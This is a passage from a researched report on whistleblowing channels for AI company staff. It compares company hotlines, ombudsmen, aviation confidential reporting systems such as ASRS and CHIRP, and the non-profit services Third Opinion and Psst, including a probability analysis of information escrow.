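The vendor works for the company and passes messages between it and the employee. It does not judge whether a model is dangerous, and it normally has no authority to publish a neglected report or take it to a regulator. An independent service such as CIRAS can itself press a company for an answer. With a vendor, the outcome depends largely on who at the company reads the report. At Anthropic, reports about breaches of the company's safety commitments go to its Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern Kaplan's own conduct.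 Kaplan can act quickly on such a report, but he also oversees the commitments that the company may have broken.

At OpenAI, a colleague could use the Integrity Line to report an employee who had taken her concern to a non-profit, because the company treats unauthorized disclosures as misconduct. The Security team might then investigate the employee. OpenAI also warns in the policy that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague, so an employee who removes details to protect herself risks having her report go uninvestigated.

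The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially if the legal department handles the reports, because company lawyers must act in the company's interest. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege over its discussions of a report. If the whistleblower later sued for retaliation, the company might be able to withhold its lawyers' notes on how it handled the report.

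### Ombudsmen

An employee can talk through a problem with an ombudsman before deciding whether to report it. The profession's standards require an ombudsman to be independent of management, neutral, informal and confidential. Ombudsmen explain options, mediate, and alert senior leaders to patterns of complaints without naming anyone. They do not conduct formal investigations, and they cannot overrule a manager or order a remedy.

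Under the same standards, telling the ombudsman does not count as notifying the company. This encourages people to speak freely, but an employee who later claims retaliation cannot cite the conversation as a report to the company. The standards also let an ombudsman break confidentiality if there is an imminent risk of serious harm. In most workplaces that might mean a threat of violence. At an AI company, the employee's concern may itself be about serious harm, and the ombudsman would have to decide whether a badly monitored model poses an imminent risk.

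Ombudsmen usually avoid keeping lasting notes about individuals, so there are few records for anyone to demand. American courts have disagreed about whether ombudsmen can be forced to reveal what they know. Two of the cases involved the ombudsman program at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. In 1991 a federal court in Missouri protected the ombudsman's confidential conversations from a former employee who was suing the company. In 1997 a federal appeals court refused to recognize such a privilege in another former employee's lawsuit because the company had not shown enough benefit to justify one. In both cases the company resisted the former employee's request for information, so confidentiality can protect employers as well as whistleblowers.

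The employer may also want the records. A company that sets up an ombudsman's office normally promises not to ask for them, but the company pays for the office and can close it.

Some companies, particularly in Germany, appoint an outside lawyer as ombudsman. The lawyer takes the whistleblower's report and passes it to the company, without her name if she wishes. The lawyer's client is the company, so the professional duty of secrecy that makes this look safer than a hotline may not protect the whistleblower. In 2016 a regional court in Bochum let prosecutors seize an ombudsman's material about an anonymous report, reasoning that the whistleblower was not the lawyer's client. An employee who hires her own lawyer avoids this problem because she is the client.

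None of the leading AI companies appears to offer an ombudsman for safety concerns. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies who could receive reports under their policies, no company chose the option "ombudsperson".

### What five companies offer

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered at least some of the institute's questions on whistleblowing, which it published in November 2025. Meta was the only one of five American companies that did not respond to the wider survey (Fortune, 2025). The answers fill gaps in what the companies have published, but they are the companies' own descriptions of policies that outsiders mostly cannot read.

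| Company | What outsiders can read | What staff can report | Who receives reports | Anonymous line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security | Yes |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety commitments | Those breaches; unpublished policies cover other matters | Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Breaches of law or its safety framework, other safety concerns, misleading statements | Board, compliance officers, Legal, HR | Yes |
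| Meta | Code of conduct | Full policy not public | Channels listed in the code | Integrity Line; full terms not public |
| xAI | Passages in its safety framework | Breaches of law or of the framework | Managers, Legal, HR | Yes |

The companies differ on whether people who have left can use their systems. OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services, but it mentions former employees only in its European appendix, not in its general definition. Contractors must usually go to their own employer first unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or an emergency. Anthropic and Google told the institute that they protect former employees, academic partners and suppliers from retaliation. Covering former employees matters because most signatories of the 2024 letter had already left their companies.

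Anthropic's published policy also seems to let research partners and evaluation organizations report to the company, according to AIWI. An outside evaluator could then tell Anthropic about a broken safety commitment, but the letter proposed that Anthropic's employees be able to tell the evaluator.

xAI has the narrowest range of reportable concerns, having selected only violations of law in the survey. In its December 2025 safety framework, xAI (2025) added that employees could anonymously report failures to follow the framework, with protection from retaliation. California now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. In the survey, Anthropic and Google also selected misleading statements to regulators, evaluators or the public, but OpenAI did not. An OpenAI employee could still report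 such a statement as misconduct if it broke a law or a company policy.

All four companies that answered claimed that the people handling reports could open investigations, even into senior managers, without management's approval and could hire outside experts. AIWI's review of OpenAI's policy left that independence in doubt. Google promised the most on timing, with an acknowledgment within seven days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. If it missed a deadline, staff could go to a regulator or another outside party. OpenAI and xAI told the institute they had no such timetable, though OpenAI introduced its deadlines for misconduct reports two months later.

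OpenAI and Google both listed an "external/independent third party" among the recipients their policies allow, which could mean a non-profit evaluator or the hotline vendor. When the institute asked whether they protected staff who turned to regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups after internal channels had failed, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all claimed full protection. Taken literally, their answer comes close to the most contentious of the letter's four principles.

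OpenAI's case shows why these survey answers need checking against the written policies. The note OpenAI added to its answer mentions only government agencies, as does the main text of its policy. The European appendix acknowledges that the law may protect disclosures to the media or civil society, but only in limited circumstances. The summary that accompanies the policy adds that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures (OpenAI, 2026). An OpenAI employee in California who took her concern about monitoring to an evaluator could not safely rely on the survey answer. Employees of Anthropic and Google would be wise to ask for the promise in writing.

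xAI claimed less. It told the institute that it protects reports to a competent regulator, and its December framework mentions reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. xAI (2026) issued a new edition of the framework in June.

### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign on Capitol Hill in July 2025. It was aimed at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out two demands:

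- Level 1, the minimum, is publication of the full policy, including who can report, who investigates, how long each stage takes, how appeals work and which rights employees can enforce.
- Level 2 is publication of evidence that the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation, whistleblowers' satisfaction and the share who later left the company.

More than thirty organizations and experts supported the campaign, according to AIWI's launch announcement. They included Transparency International, the Government Accountability Project, the Future of Life Institute, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell, who had also endorsed the 2024 letter. The National Whistleblower Center, which advises against using internal channels, also joined. Its support is consistent with that advice, because employees can better judge a channel's risks if they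 can read its rules.

AIWI argues that these policies contain procedures and no trade secrets, and that companies in other industries, such as the chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken, already publish theirs. In July 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it kept its policy private because the policy applied only to xAI employees. That is a weak reason, because prospective employees also need to know how a company treats people who raise concerns.

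OpenAI had already met the first demand by publishing its policy in October 2024, before the campaign began. The other American companies had released at most fragments of theirs. Anthropic published its policy on breaches of safety commitments in December 2025, and AIWI then counted four of the six companies as still not having published. AIWI's comparison table used a stricter standard, and in June 2026 it listed only OpenAI at Level 1 and no company at Level 2. Anthropic has come closest to meeting the second demand by promising to monitor its system and to conduct internal and external reviews. It also informally gave METR some information about how staff used the system.

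The companies' motives are open to question. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of OpenAI's policy was public relations, since the policy came out after the row over exit agreements. AIWI noted that Anthropic had published its policy without being forced to by a scandal.

Publishing whistleblowing policies has allowed outsiders to criticize them in detail. AIWI and a group of legal scholars and practitioners reviewed OpenAI's original three-page policy and sent the company thirteen recommendations. The thirteen-page version of January 2026 fully or partly addressed eight of them, although OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the review. AIWI found that the new policy still offers no appeal to a whistleblower who disagrees with the outcome, and that the promise not to reveal her identity without her consent appears only in the European appendix.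 But a better policy does not change who controls the investigation. Koch, who helps lead AIWI, argued in October 2026 that under voluntary self-policing, a company shares only what it wants to.

### Do internal hotlines work?

The largest study that AIWI cites, from George Washington University in 2020, covered nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. This suggests that a busy hotline can be a good sign, because staff trust it enough to use it. The study cannot show that hotlines caused the difference, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid trouble. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of AI risks that don't involve breaking the law.

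A survey by EQS of more than 1,200 companies produced a similarly favorable result. A third of the companies that had lost money through misconduct had uncovered more than 80 percent of the damage through their whistleblowing channels. EQS sells such channels, and the figures exclude damage that the companies never discovered.

Other evidence suggests that the channels vary widely in quality. An evaluation of more than seventy companies in the Netherlands ranked Google's system among the bottom three. Many of the current and former AI company staff whom AIWI interviewed did not know or understand their company's system, and some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or damage their careers. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken a whistleblowing course. These accounts illustrate problems that can occur, but they are weaker evidence of how common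 the problems are because AIWI's campaign page does not give the number of people interviewed.

The main argument for improving internal systems is that many people use them. According to the SEC's 2021 report, three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received its awards had first tried to raise the matter internally. AIWI expects the share in AI to be at least as high, because regulators know so little about what happens inside the companies. If so, a modest improvement to a company's own channel could reach more people than a new outside body would. The SEC figure may be too low, because it leaves out everyone whose company fixed the problem. But half of the thirty well-known whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample went outside first, so the pattern may depend on the kind of case.

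The same people also appear to face most of the retaliation. AIWI reports that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. Whether this makes internal reporting more dangerous depends on how many people start there. If 75 of every 100 whistleblowers report internally first and they account for 95 percent of the retaliation cases, their risk is about six times that of the others:

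$$\frac{95/75}{5/25} \approx 6.3$$

If 95 of every 100 report internally first, the risks are equal. The sixfold estimate is unreliable because the 75 percent figure comes from award winners, a different group from the people in the retaliation cases. There is still good reason to expect some difference in risk, because an employer can punish only someone it knows or suspects is a whistleblower, and it may not learn of a confidential report to a regulator.

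AIWI's advice to insiders is more cautious than its campaign might suggest. It urges them to consult an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern internally, and to consider whether senior management already knows about the problem and whether the report would conflict with the company's commercial aims.

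## Confidential safety reporting in aviation

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which is neither their employer nor their regulator, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA is part of the government, so ASRS is not the kind of independent organization the 2024 letter asked for. But Britain copied the system in 1982 and later turned its version, CHIRP, into a charity.

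### Why NASA receives the reports

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning others, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

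The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting program in April 1975. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend the certificates they need to work, so pilots who told it about their mistakes risked punishment. The FAA decided it would learn more if someone else received the reports, and it signed an agreement with NASA that August. NASA employed researchers who studied human error, and it had no power to penalize anyone. The FAA still agreed to pay for the system.

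### The path of one report

Suppose a co-pilot misreads a chart and her aircraft descends below its assigned altitude, but nobody is hurt. She fills in NASA's form, on paper or online, and enters her name and telephone number in a section called the identification strip.

Two analysts read each report within three to five days, according to NASA (2021). Each analyst has at least ten years' experience in a field such as flying, air traffic control or maintenance, and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. If something is unclear, an analyst calls the person who filed the report. NASA then stamps the report's identification strip with the date and time and sends it back to that person without keeping a copy.

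The analysts also remove anything in the text that could identify her or the other people involved. They decide case by case which details to cut, because cutting too much would make the report useless. If the captain has reported the same descent, they combine the two accounts. They classify the event, check the result and destroy the original. The edited version may then go into a public database.

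If the chart itself was misleading, ASRS sends an alert to someone who can correct it. Urgent information goes out as soon as the analysts have removed the names.

Her report starts out confidential and becomes one that NASA can no longer trace to her. She cannot verify this anonymity and has to trust NASA not to copy the strip, but the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality. The strip also lets her prove later, if she wants to, that she made a report and when, which is often difficult with anonymous reports.

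### What the pilot gets in return

The FAA promises not to seek ASRS reports or use them to punish anyone. It may still hear about the descent from another source, such as the air traffic controller. In that case it will not fine the co-pilot or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
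3. No FAA enforcement action has found her in violation of the rules in the five years before the incident.
4. She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is her proof that she met the last condition. The waiver spares her the penalty, but the FAA may still find that she broke a rule. That finding could disqualify her from a waiver if she made another mistake within five years.

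The number of reports that now arrive under the limited waiver suggests that opponents of limiting immunity were too pessimistic. Some in the industry thought that anything short of full immunity would ruin the system. When the FAA proposed reducing immunity in 1979, opponents warned a congressional committee that safety would suffer.

The protections don't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA tells people on its form not to report them there. If someone does so anyway, NASA passes the report on with the person's name attached. Crime reports go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

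### What the reports have changed

ASRS generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since it began. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026. Staff have issued about 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. The other reports are useful mainly in bulk, for research on recurring problems and for a monthly newsletter.

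NASA says the reports contributed to several changes. These include the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight, such as takeoff and landing, and the onboard system that warns pilots of a possible collision. In a smaller change, the pilot who is not at the controls was renamed from "Pilot Not Flying" to "Pilot Monitoring", which better describes what that pilot should be doing. NASA concedes that nobody can count the accidents these changes prevented.

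ASRS cannot order anyone to act on an alert. Each year from 1999 to 2006, recipients responded to between 24 and 36 percent of its alerts and less urgent notices, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Excluding manufacturers, the rate was higher every year, ranging from 32 to 82 percent, so manufacturers must have responded less often than average. These figures are old, and a company can fix a fault without writing back, but they are a poor sign for a channel that depends on manufacturers' cooperation.

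### CHIRP

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, founded CHIRP in 1982 with an air force medical institute. Since 1996 CHIRP has been an independent charitable trust with its own board, although most of its aviation money still comes from the government. According to CHIRP's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025), the CAA was the aviation program's only funder that year, with a grant of £279,508, and it also nominated one of the trustees. CHIRP keeps the safety reports it receives on its own computer systems, which the CAA cannot access.

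The program is small. In 2023–24 it had the equivalent of 2.2 full-time paid staff, according to CHIRP's *Aviation Programme Report for FY2023-24* (2024), and volunteer experts advised on the reports. The following year it spent about £269,000 and accepted 477 reports, or around £560 per report.

It is hard to tell whether the CAA's money makes CHIRP more cautious. In response to a five-year review of CHIRP, a pilots' association, the Honourable Company of Air Pilots (2014), strongly supported the program but wanted it to be tougher with the regulator, airlines and airports. The association had the impression that CHIRP's sister program for shipping, which gets most of its money from maritime charities, was already tougher, but thought this might be due to how CHIRP wrote its newsletters.

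CHIRP does not accept anonymous reports, but only the staff member handling a report knows who sent it. CHIRP contacts a company or the CAA only with the sender's permission, and it removes identifying details first. It deletes the sender's personal data when the case closes. It has to keep names longer than NASA would, sometimes for months, because it takes up individual complaints and passes the answers back to the sender.

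CHIRP has no statutory authority, so it cannot demand documents or make a company reply. In 2024–25 it took up 69 of its 477 aviation reports with companies or regulators. One airline changed its boarding policy after a report that ground staff had tried to declare boarding complete while passengers were still queuing inside the aircraft door. Another gave crews more days off between certain trips after several of its pilots complained of fatigue.

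In a third case, a captain reported that the cabin had reached the high 30s Celsius before boarding and that an elderly passenger had later shown symptoms of a heart attack. CHIRP asked the CAA, whose medical department replied that no law sets a maximum cabin temperature. CHIRP's published comment ended by leaving passengers to make sure they drank enough. An independent organization can receive reports of a danger that no law prohibits, but there may be nobody who can enforce a remedy.

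Some of CHIRP's influence comes from its link to the regulator. It reports to the CAA every month, and in 2023–24 it supplied seventeen assessments of individual organizations. These covered how the organizations had responded to its inquiries, so an airline that ignores CHIRP risks looking bad to the CAA. Even so, the Honourable Company of Air Pilots thought formal reporting was nearly always more effective, because investigators who can talk openly with the people involved get the facts sooner.

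CHIRP's shipping program has no official connection with the countries that register ships. In 2024–25 it approached fifteen of them about safety concerns, and it says all but two acted. This suggests that an organization with expertise and persistence can get some results without a formal link. But CHIRP still needed those countries to use their legal power over the ships.

### How AI companies differ

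The FAA can offer to waive pilots' penalties because it licenses them and could otherwise punish them. No American agency licenses AI researchers, so there is no equivalent penalty to waive. The employee in the monitoring example fears her employer, and the FAA's waiver does not stop employers from disciplining anyone. She also wants to report something her colleagues chose to do, while the waiver is an incentive for people to admit their own accidental mistakes.

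An AI company could make a similar promise to its staff, such as agreeing not to discipline an engineer who accidentally left monitoring switched off and reported it within ten days. That would probably lead staff to report more accidental mistakes, but it would do little for someone who thinks management has approved an unsafe test.

A sender's identity is also easier to hide in aviation than at AI developers. Thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports under the same rules, so a report can still be useful without its date and airline. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a useful detail may point to a single team. Even in aviation, CHIRP could not disguise some reports well enough to print them in 2023–24, and wrote about the issues in general terms instead.

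Pilots and controllers broadly agree on what counts as an incident, such as two aircraft passing too close together or one leaving its assigned altitude. CHIRP can classify such events using categories from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations' aviation agency. AI has no equally settled list, so two developers might disagree about whether the same weekend of unmonitored testing was an incident or ordinary research. An outside body would have to define incidents before it could count reports or compare companies.

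Copying ASRS's rule on crimes would be dangerous. An employee who reports that her company lied to a regulator may be reporting a crime, and under that rule the recipient would send her name to the authorities. The rule suits a system for learning from honest mistakes, but in a whistleblower channel it would expose some of the people with the most serious information.

The lesson of Flight 514 applies better to AI companies. Its passengers died because of a hazard that another airline already knew about, and AI companies could likewise discover the same weakness in their testing one after another. ASRS accepts copies of reports from airlines' internal systems, and by 2010 it had electronic links with 57 airlines, according to NASA. Shipping companies and other organizations gave CHIRP 980 of their own internal reports in 2024–25, more than three times as many as individuals sent to the same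 program. AI developers could send their incident reports, with the names removed, to a shared outside body. This would spread the lessons a company was willing to share, but an employee whose company was hiding a problem would still need another way to report it.

### What ASRS missed at Boeing

In some ways an AI developer is more like an aircraft manufacturer than an airline, because it makes its important safety decisions during design and testing, where few outsiders can see them. ASRS is weakest at these stages of aircraft development.

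Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Faulty sensor readings had caused new flight-control software to push the nose down. Between the two crashes, an American captain complained in a report to ASRS that the flight manual was inadequate. ASRS had therefore received information about part of the problem, but from a pilot who flew the aircraft after it had entered service, while the people who knew how the software was designed worked at Boeing.

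In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737-9 near Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB. The aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Factory workers were in a much better position to spot the missing bolts than the crew, who had no practical way to notice them.

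Anyone may report to ASRS, including factory workers, but its monthly figures have no separate category for them. The waiver offers little protection to an assembly worker who holds no FAA certificate. CHIRP's *Aviation Programme* explicitly invites reports from people who design and build aircraft. However, CHIRP received only nineteen engineering reports of any kind in 2024–25, and most engineers who use it work in maintenance.

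### The aviation whistleblower statute

In 2000, Congress passed a separate law, known as AIR21, that forbids airlines and their contractors to retaliate against employees for giving their employer or the federal government information about suspected violations of FAA rules or other federal aviation safety law. In 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, Congress expressly extended the law to aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers.

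An employee has 90 days after the retaliation to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate her and pay her lost wages. She has to show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company can still win, but only by showing with clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her the same way without the report.

Under the law's wording, protection can depend on who receives the report. NASA is part of the federal government, so a mechanic who tells ASRS about a suspected violation appears to be covered. She would probably not be covered if she told only an American charity modelled on CHIRP. AIR21 also does not clearly protect someone who reports a danger that no rule forbids, such as the overheated cabin.

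## Third Opinion and Psst: outside expert advice and stored evidence

Two small non-profits offer AI insiders help before they have reported anything. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs Third Opinion, which puts an insider's question to outside experts without asking her for secrets. Psst stores an insider's account in an encrypted online "safe" until she wants a lawyer or until a colleague deposits a similar account. Both come closer to the independent organization in the 2024 letter than anything the companies have set up, though each fills only part of that role.

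### The AI Whistleblower Initiative

Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, two former technology entrepreneurs, founded the initiative in early 2024 under the name OAISIS. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Koch said his interest began with arms races. He reasoned that companies racing to build AI can hardly agree to be careful if they can't trust each other's statements about safety, and he saw whistleblowing as one way to make those statements more reliable. The team spoke to about 170 governance researchers and some insiders before building anything.

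OAISIS launched Third Opinion in December 2024, after developing it with one of that year's OpenAI whistleblowers. William Saunders, who had signed the 2024 letter, endorsed the service in OAISIS's launch announcement, *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024).

AIWI is a project of Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a German association founded in 2006, so some of its finances are public. National Philanthropic Trust UK gave between €220,001 and €230,000 for AIWI in 2025, according to the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). That was nearly two-thirds of the donations the association received that year. The trust manages giving for other people, so the entry may not show who the original donors were. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, has also made modest donations, which makes him a friendly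 interviewer.

### How a question reaches an expert

Suppose the employee in the monitoring example wants to know whether she is right to worry. AIWI's *Third Opinion* sets out the process:

1. On a private computer, she writes a question that contains no confidential information and nothing that points to her or her employer. AIWI suggests using an AI model that runs on her own machine to disguise her writing style.
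2. She submits the question over Tor to a GlobaLeaks server that AIWI runs in Germany. She gets login details and has to check back every day or two, because AIWI keeps no address to which it could send a notification.
3. AIWI arranges a call through anonymous software, with her camera off and no real names. They refine the question and discuss which experts to ask. She can suggest people she would not dare to contact herself.
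4. AIWI approaches the experts, who see the question only after agreeing to keep it confidential. They must have no meaningful connection with her employer. She does not normally learn their names, but she can refuse to let unnamed experts see her question.
5. AIWI passes the answers to her and carries any follow-up questions back and forth. This can take several weeks.
6. If the answers reassure her, the process ends. If not, AIWI refers her to an organization with lawyers, to whom she can give the confidential details under legal privilege, which generally protects what a client tells a lawyer.

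AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity and promises never to act on a question without the employee's consent. It can also introduce the experts to her lawyers where the law permits, according to AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*. That introduction matters because it is the first point at which someone with technical knowledge might see the evidence.

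AIWI illustrates the service with an invented employee, Tom, whose company doesn't publish the results of its model tests. He first asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" After the call, his question covers which factors should decide whether a company publishes, when it should hold back, and what other leading developers have done. In the example, three researchers answer, and Tom uses their answers to persuade his team to change its policy.

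### When the question gives away the secret

A disclosure tells the recipient what happened. A general question asks only what should happen, and the employee compares the answer with facts she keeps to herself. The difference is easy to see in the extreme cases and hard to maintain in between. Take three ways of asking about the weekend on which the company ran an unreleased model without monitoring:

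- What monitoring should a developer have when it tests an unreleased model?
- How dangerous would it be to switch off monitoring during such a test?
- Would a weekend be too long to run an unreleased model with its monitoring off?

Any researcher might ask the first question, and the company would struggle to call it a breach of confidentiality. The third effectively reveals the incident. The second is phrased as a hypothetical, but an expert who receives it through Third Opinion has reason to suspect that it describes a real event. AIWI's checklist asks users to confirm that they have an unpublished concern about their own organization and that it relates to frontier AI (the most advanced models). The expert can therefore guess that somebody at one of a few companies has probably seen monitoring switched off. If only one company is known to be testing a new model that month, the expert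 may also guess which company it is.

AIWI tells users to imagine a knowledgeable member of their team reading the question and to ask whether that person could identify the source. This is a sensible test, but the employee has to apply it mostly on her own because AIWI does not know who attended which meeting. Some concerns may fail this test however she words them. One of AIWI's own examples is a company making "massive progress in automating ML research" without telling the public or setting up internal oversight, and if that progress is secret, a question that assumes it discloses it.

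Experts may also draw on a question in their own research, as long as they don't reveal where it came from. AIWI considers any stricter promise unworkable, because a suitable expert is probably already studying the subject. A paper on unmonitored weekend tests could still reach the twelve people who knew about one.

An employee who asks the safest kind of question also gets the least specific answer. An expert can describe good monitoring without being able to tell her whether her employer's is bad, and AIWI doesn't guarantee that it can find an expert or that the expert will be right. Labenz's own experience shows how missing facts can mislead someone. He tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022, months before its release, and thought the safety measures inadequate. He consulted friends in AI safety and then went to the board, after which OpenAI dropped him from the testing program. When ChatGPT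 came out soon afterwards, he found that OpenAI had better controls than he had inferred from its refusal to answer his questions, which only OpenAI could have told him earlier.

### Surveys of insiders

AIWI has surveyed employees of the leading AI companies anonymously, using a separate link for each company and later a public one. Koch reported these early results in The Cognitive Revolution:

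- About half had little confidence in their ability to judge whether something was a serious risk.
- None was confident that the government would understand or act on a report.
- More than 90 percent could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers.
- Some 55 percent worked for a company that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know that the policy existed.

The first result is the best evidence that insiders need something like Third Opinion. One respondent, in Koch's paraphrase, worried about turning minor issues into major crises. The second result supports having an expert body outside government, although it measures what employees believe about officials, not how officials would perform.

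These figures are preliminary. Koch gave percentages while the survey was still running, and a unanimous answer is weaker evidence if few people had responded. AIWI distributed the first survey links partly through its own network, so respondents may have thought about whistleblowing more than their colleagues had. If so, general awareness of support organizations could be even lower than the survey suggests.

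AIWI developed a newer survey with Coventry University that is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks how they evaluate concerns and what stops them from speaking up. AIWI plans to publish a report, but its survey page has no results.

AIWI also has to confirm that anonymous survey respondents work where they claim to. It asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, looks for inconsistent responses, and monitors "metadata on survey completion", although the same page promises "no metadata collection". The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but an employee deciding whether to trust the form cannot tell whether they do.

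### What Psst keeps in its safe

Jennifer Gibson, Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras founded Psst in 2024. Gibson, a lawyer, had run a whistleblower protection program at The Signals Network, another support group, where Petras had headed operations. Scorah had helped insiders publish their accounts. Their seed money came from a Silicon Valley community charity and from individual donors they declined to name, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Whisper Networking* (2025).

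Gibson told the magazine about three people who each knew part of a story about how Meta moderated posts on the war in Gaza. Each was working with a different journalist or civil-society group, none of them had the whole story, and it never came out. Psst's safe, which opened in January 2025, is meant to bring such partial accounts together.

Before the employee can write anything, Psst's site asks whether she is using a work device or network, and tells her to leave if she is. She then chooses her employer and subject from menus and describes what she knows. A single document or an unconfirmed suspicion is enough. Her browser encrypts the description before sending it, and only Psst's legal team has the key. Psst says it leaves the company's name and the area of work unencrypted so that the lawyers can look for matches. It also claims that an intruder in the database would see only "garbled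 code", but this can hardly be true of the company's name and the area of work if the database holds them.

The employee can ask for a consultation with the lawyers immediately, which Psst aims to arrange within five days, or ask them to contact her only if someone else deposits a related concern. She can withhold her name from the lawyers too, but she has to leave some means of contact, such as a new encrypted email address, or Psst can do nothing with the deposit.

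When two entries list the same company and area of work, the lawyers decrypt those whose owners asked to hear about matches. They speak to each person separately, without revealing who the other is. The two may eventually agree to meet and act together, or one may withdraw. If they go ahead, Psst can help them file a report with a regulator, brief Congress or find a journalist. Entries are therefore released from the safe only to a lawyer, and every later step needs the insider's approval.

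AIWI tries to avoid receiving secrets and deletes conversations quickly, so a court order would yield little of value. Psst, however, has to store secrets, possibly for years, so that it can match them with a second witness's account. It promises to fight any attempt to make it hand over deposits, but TIME points out that an opponent could sue for the decryption key.

### Information escrow

Psst's safe is a form of information escrow, in which a third party holds a report and releases it only when set conditions are met. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic set out the theory in *Information Escrows* (2012). They were concerned with people who each know something damaging but may all stay silent because the first accuser has no corroboration and takes the greatest risk. An escrow lets an accuser submit a report that goes forward only if another person also submits one.

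Sexual harassment is their leading example. Callisto built an encrypted service of this kind for American college students, which matches reports that contain the same unique identifier for an alleged perpetrator. Gibson told the Global Investigative Journalism Network, in *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, that she had loosely modelled Psst's safe on Callisto's service.

The comparison with Callisto is useful but imperfect. Two Callisto reports that identify the same man are clearly about the same danger, and they usually describe separate assaults, so each strengthens the other. Two deposits about "AI safety" at one large company might be unrelated. If they do concern the same event, they come from two people who saw it, possibly the only two who objected to it.

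Suppose five employees witnessed a dangerous test, each deposits a report with probability 0.3, and they decide independently. The safe opens when it holds two matching reports. The easiest way to find the chance of release is to subtract the chances of getting no reports and exactly one:

$$1 - 0.7^5 - 5 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^4 = 1 - 0.168 - 0.360 \approx 0.47$$

The lawyers see the reports in 47 percent of cases. In another 36 percent, one witness has made a deposit and nothing happens. The chance of release changes sharply with the number of witnesses and the threshold:

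| Witnesses | One report needed | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.7% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 47.2% | 16.3% |
| 12 | 98.6% | 91.5% | 74.7% |

An escrow therefore works well when many people know about a problem and badly when the company confines that knowledge to a few. Twelve people knew about the weekend in the earlier example, so release would be very likely at a threshold of two. If only three had known, release would be unlikely at that threshold and almost impossible at a threshold of three.

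The table leaves out the main reason for an escrow, which is that people may be willing to deposit a report when they would never make one alone. With five witnesses, open reporting produces at least one report in 47 percent of cases if each person has a 12 percent chance of speaking up. An escrow that raises each witness's willingness to 30 percent therefore brings out more information only if that willingness would otherwise be below 12 percent. Gibson expects collective reporting to encourage more people to speak, but showing an increase of that size would require evidence about actual employees.

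Matching can also fail if one witness files the weekend under safety and another under security. If three in ten deposits go into a category nobody else chooses, the effective probability falls from 0.3 to 0.21, and the chance of release with five witnesses drops to 28 percent. Broader categories would avoid this but produce more false matches.

The wait for a second report may be the most serious problem in AI cases. Suppose each of the five has a 30 percent chance of making a deposit within a year, spread evenly over time. The chance that at least two reports have arrived is 47 percent after a year, about 5 percent after three months and under 1 percent after one month. A company could finish testing a model and release it well before the second report arrives. A depositor can ask Psst for a lawyer at any time instead of waiting for the threshold, but she has to realize that waiting has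 become dangerous.

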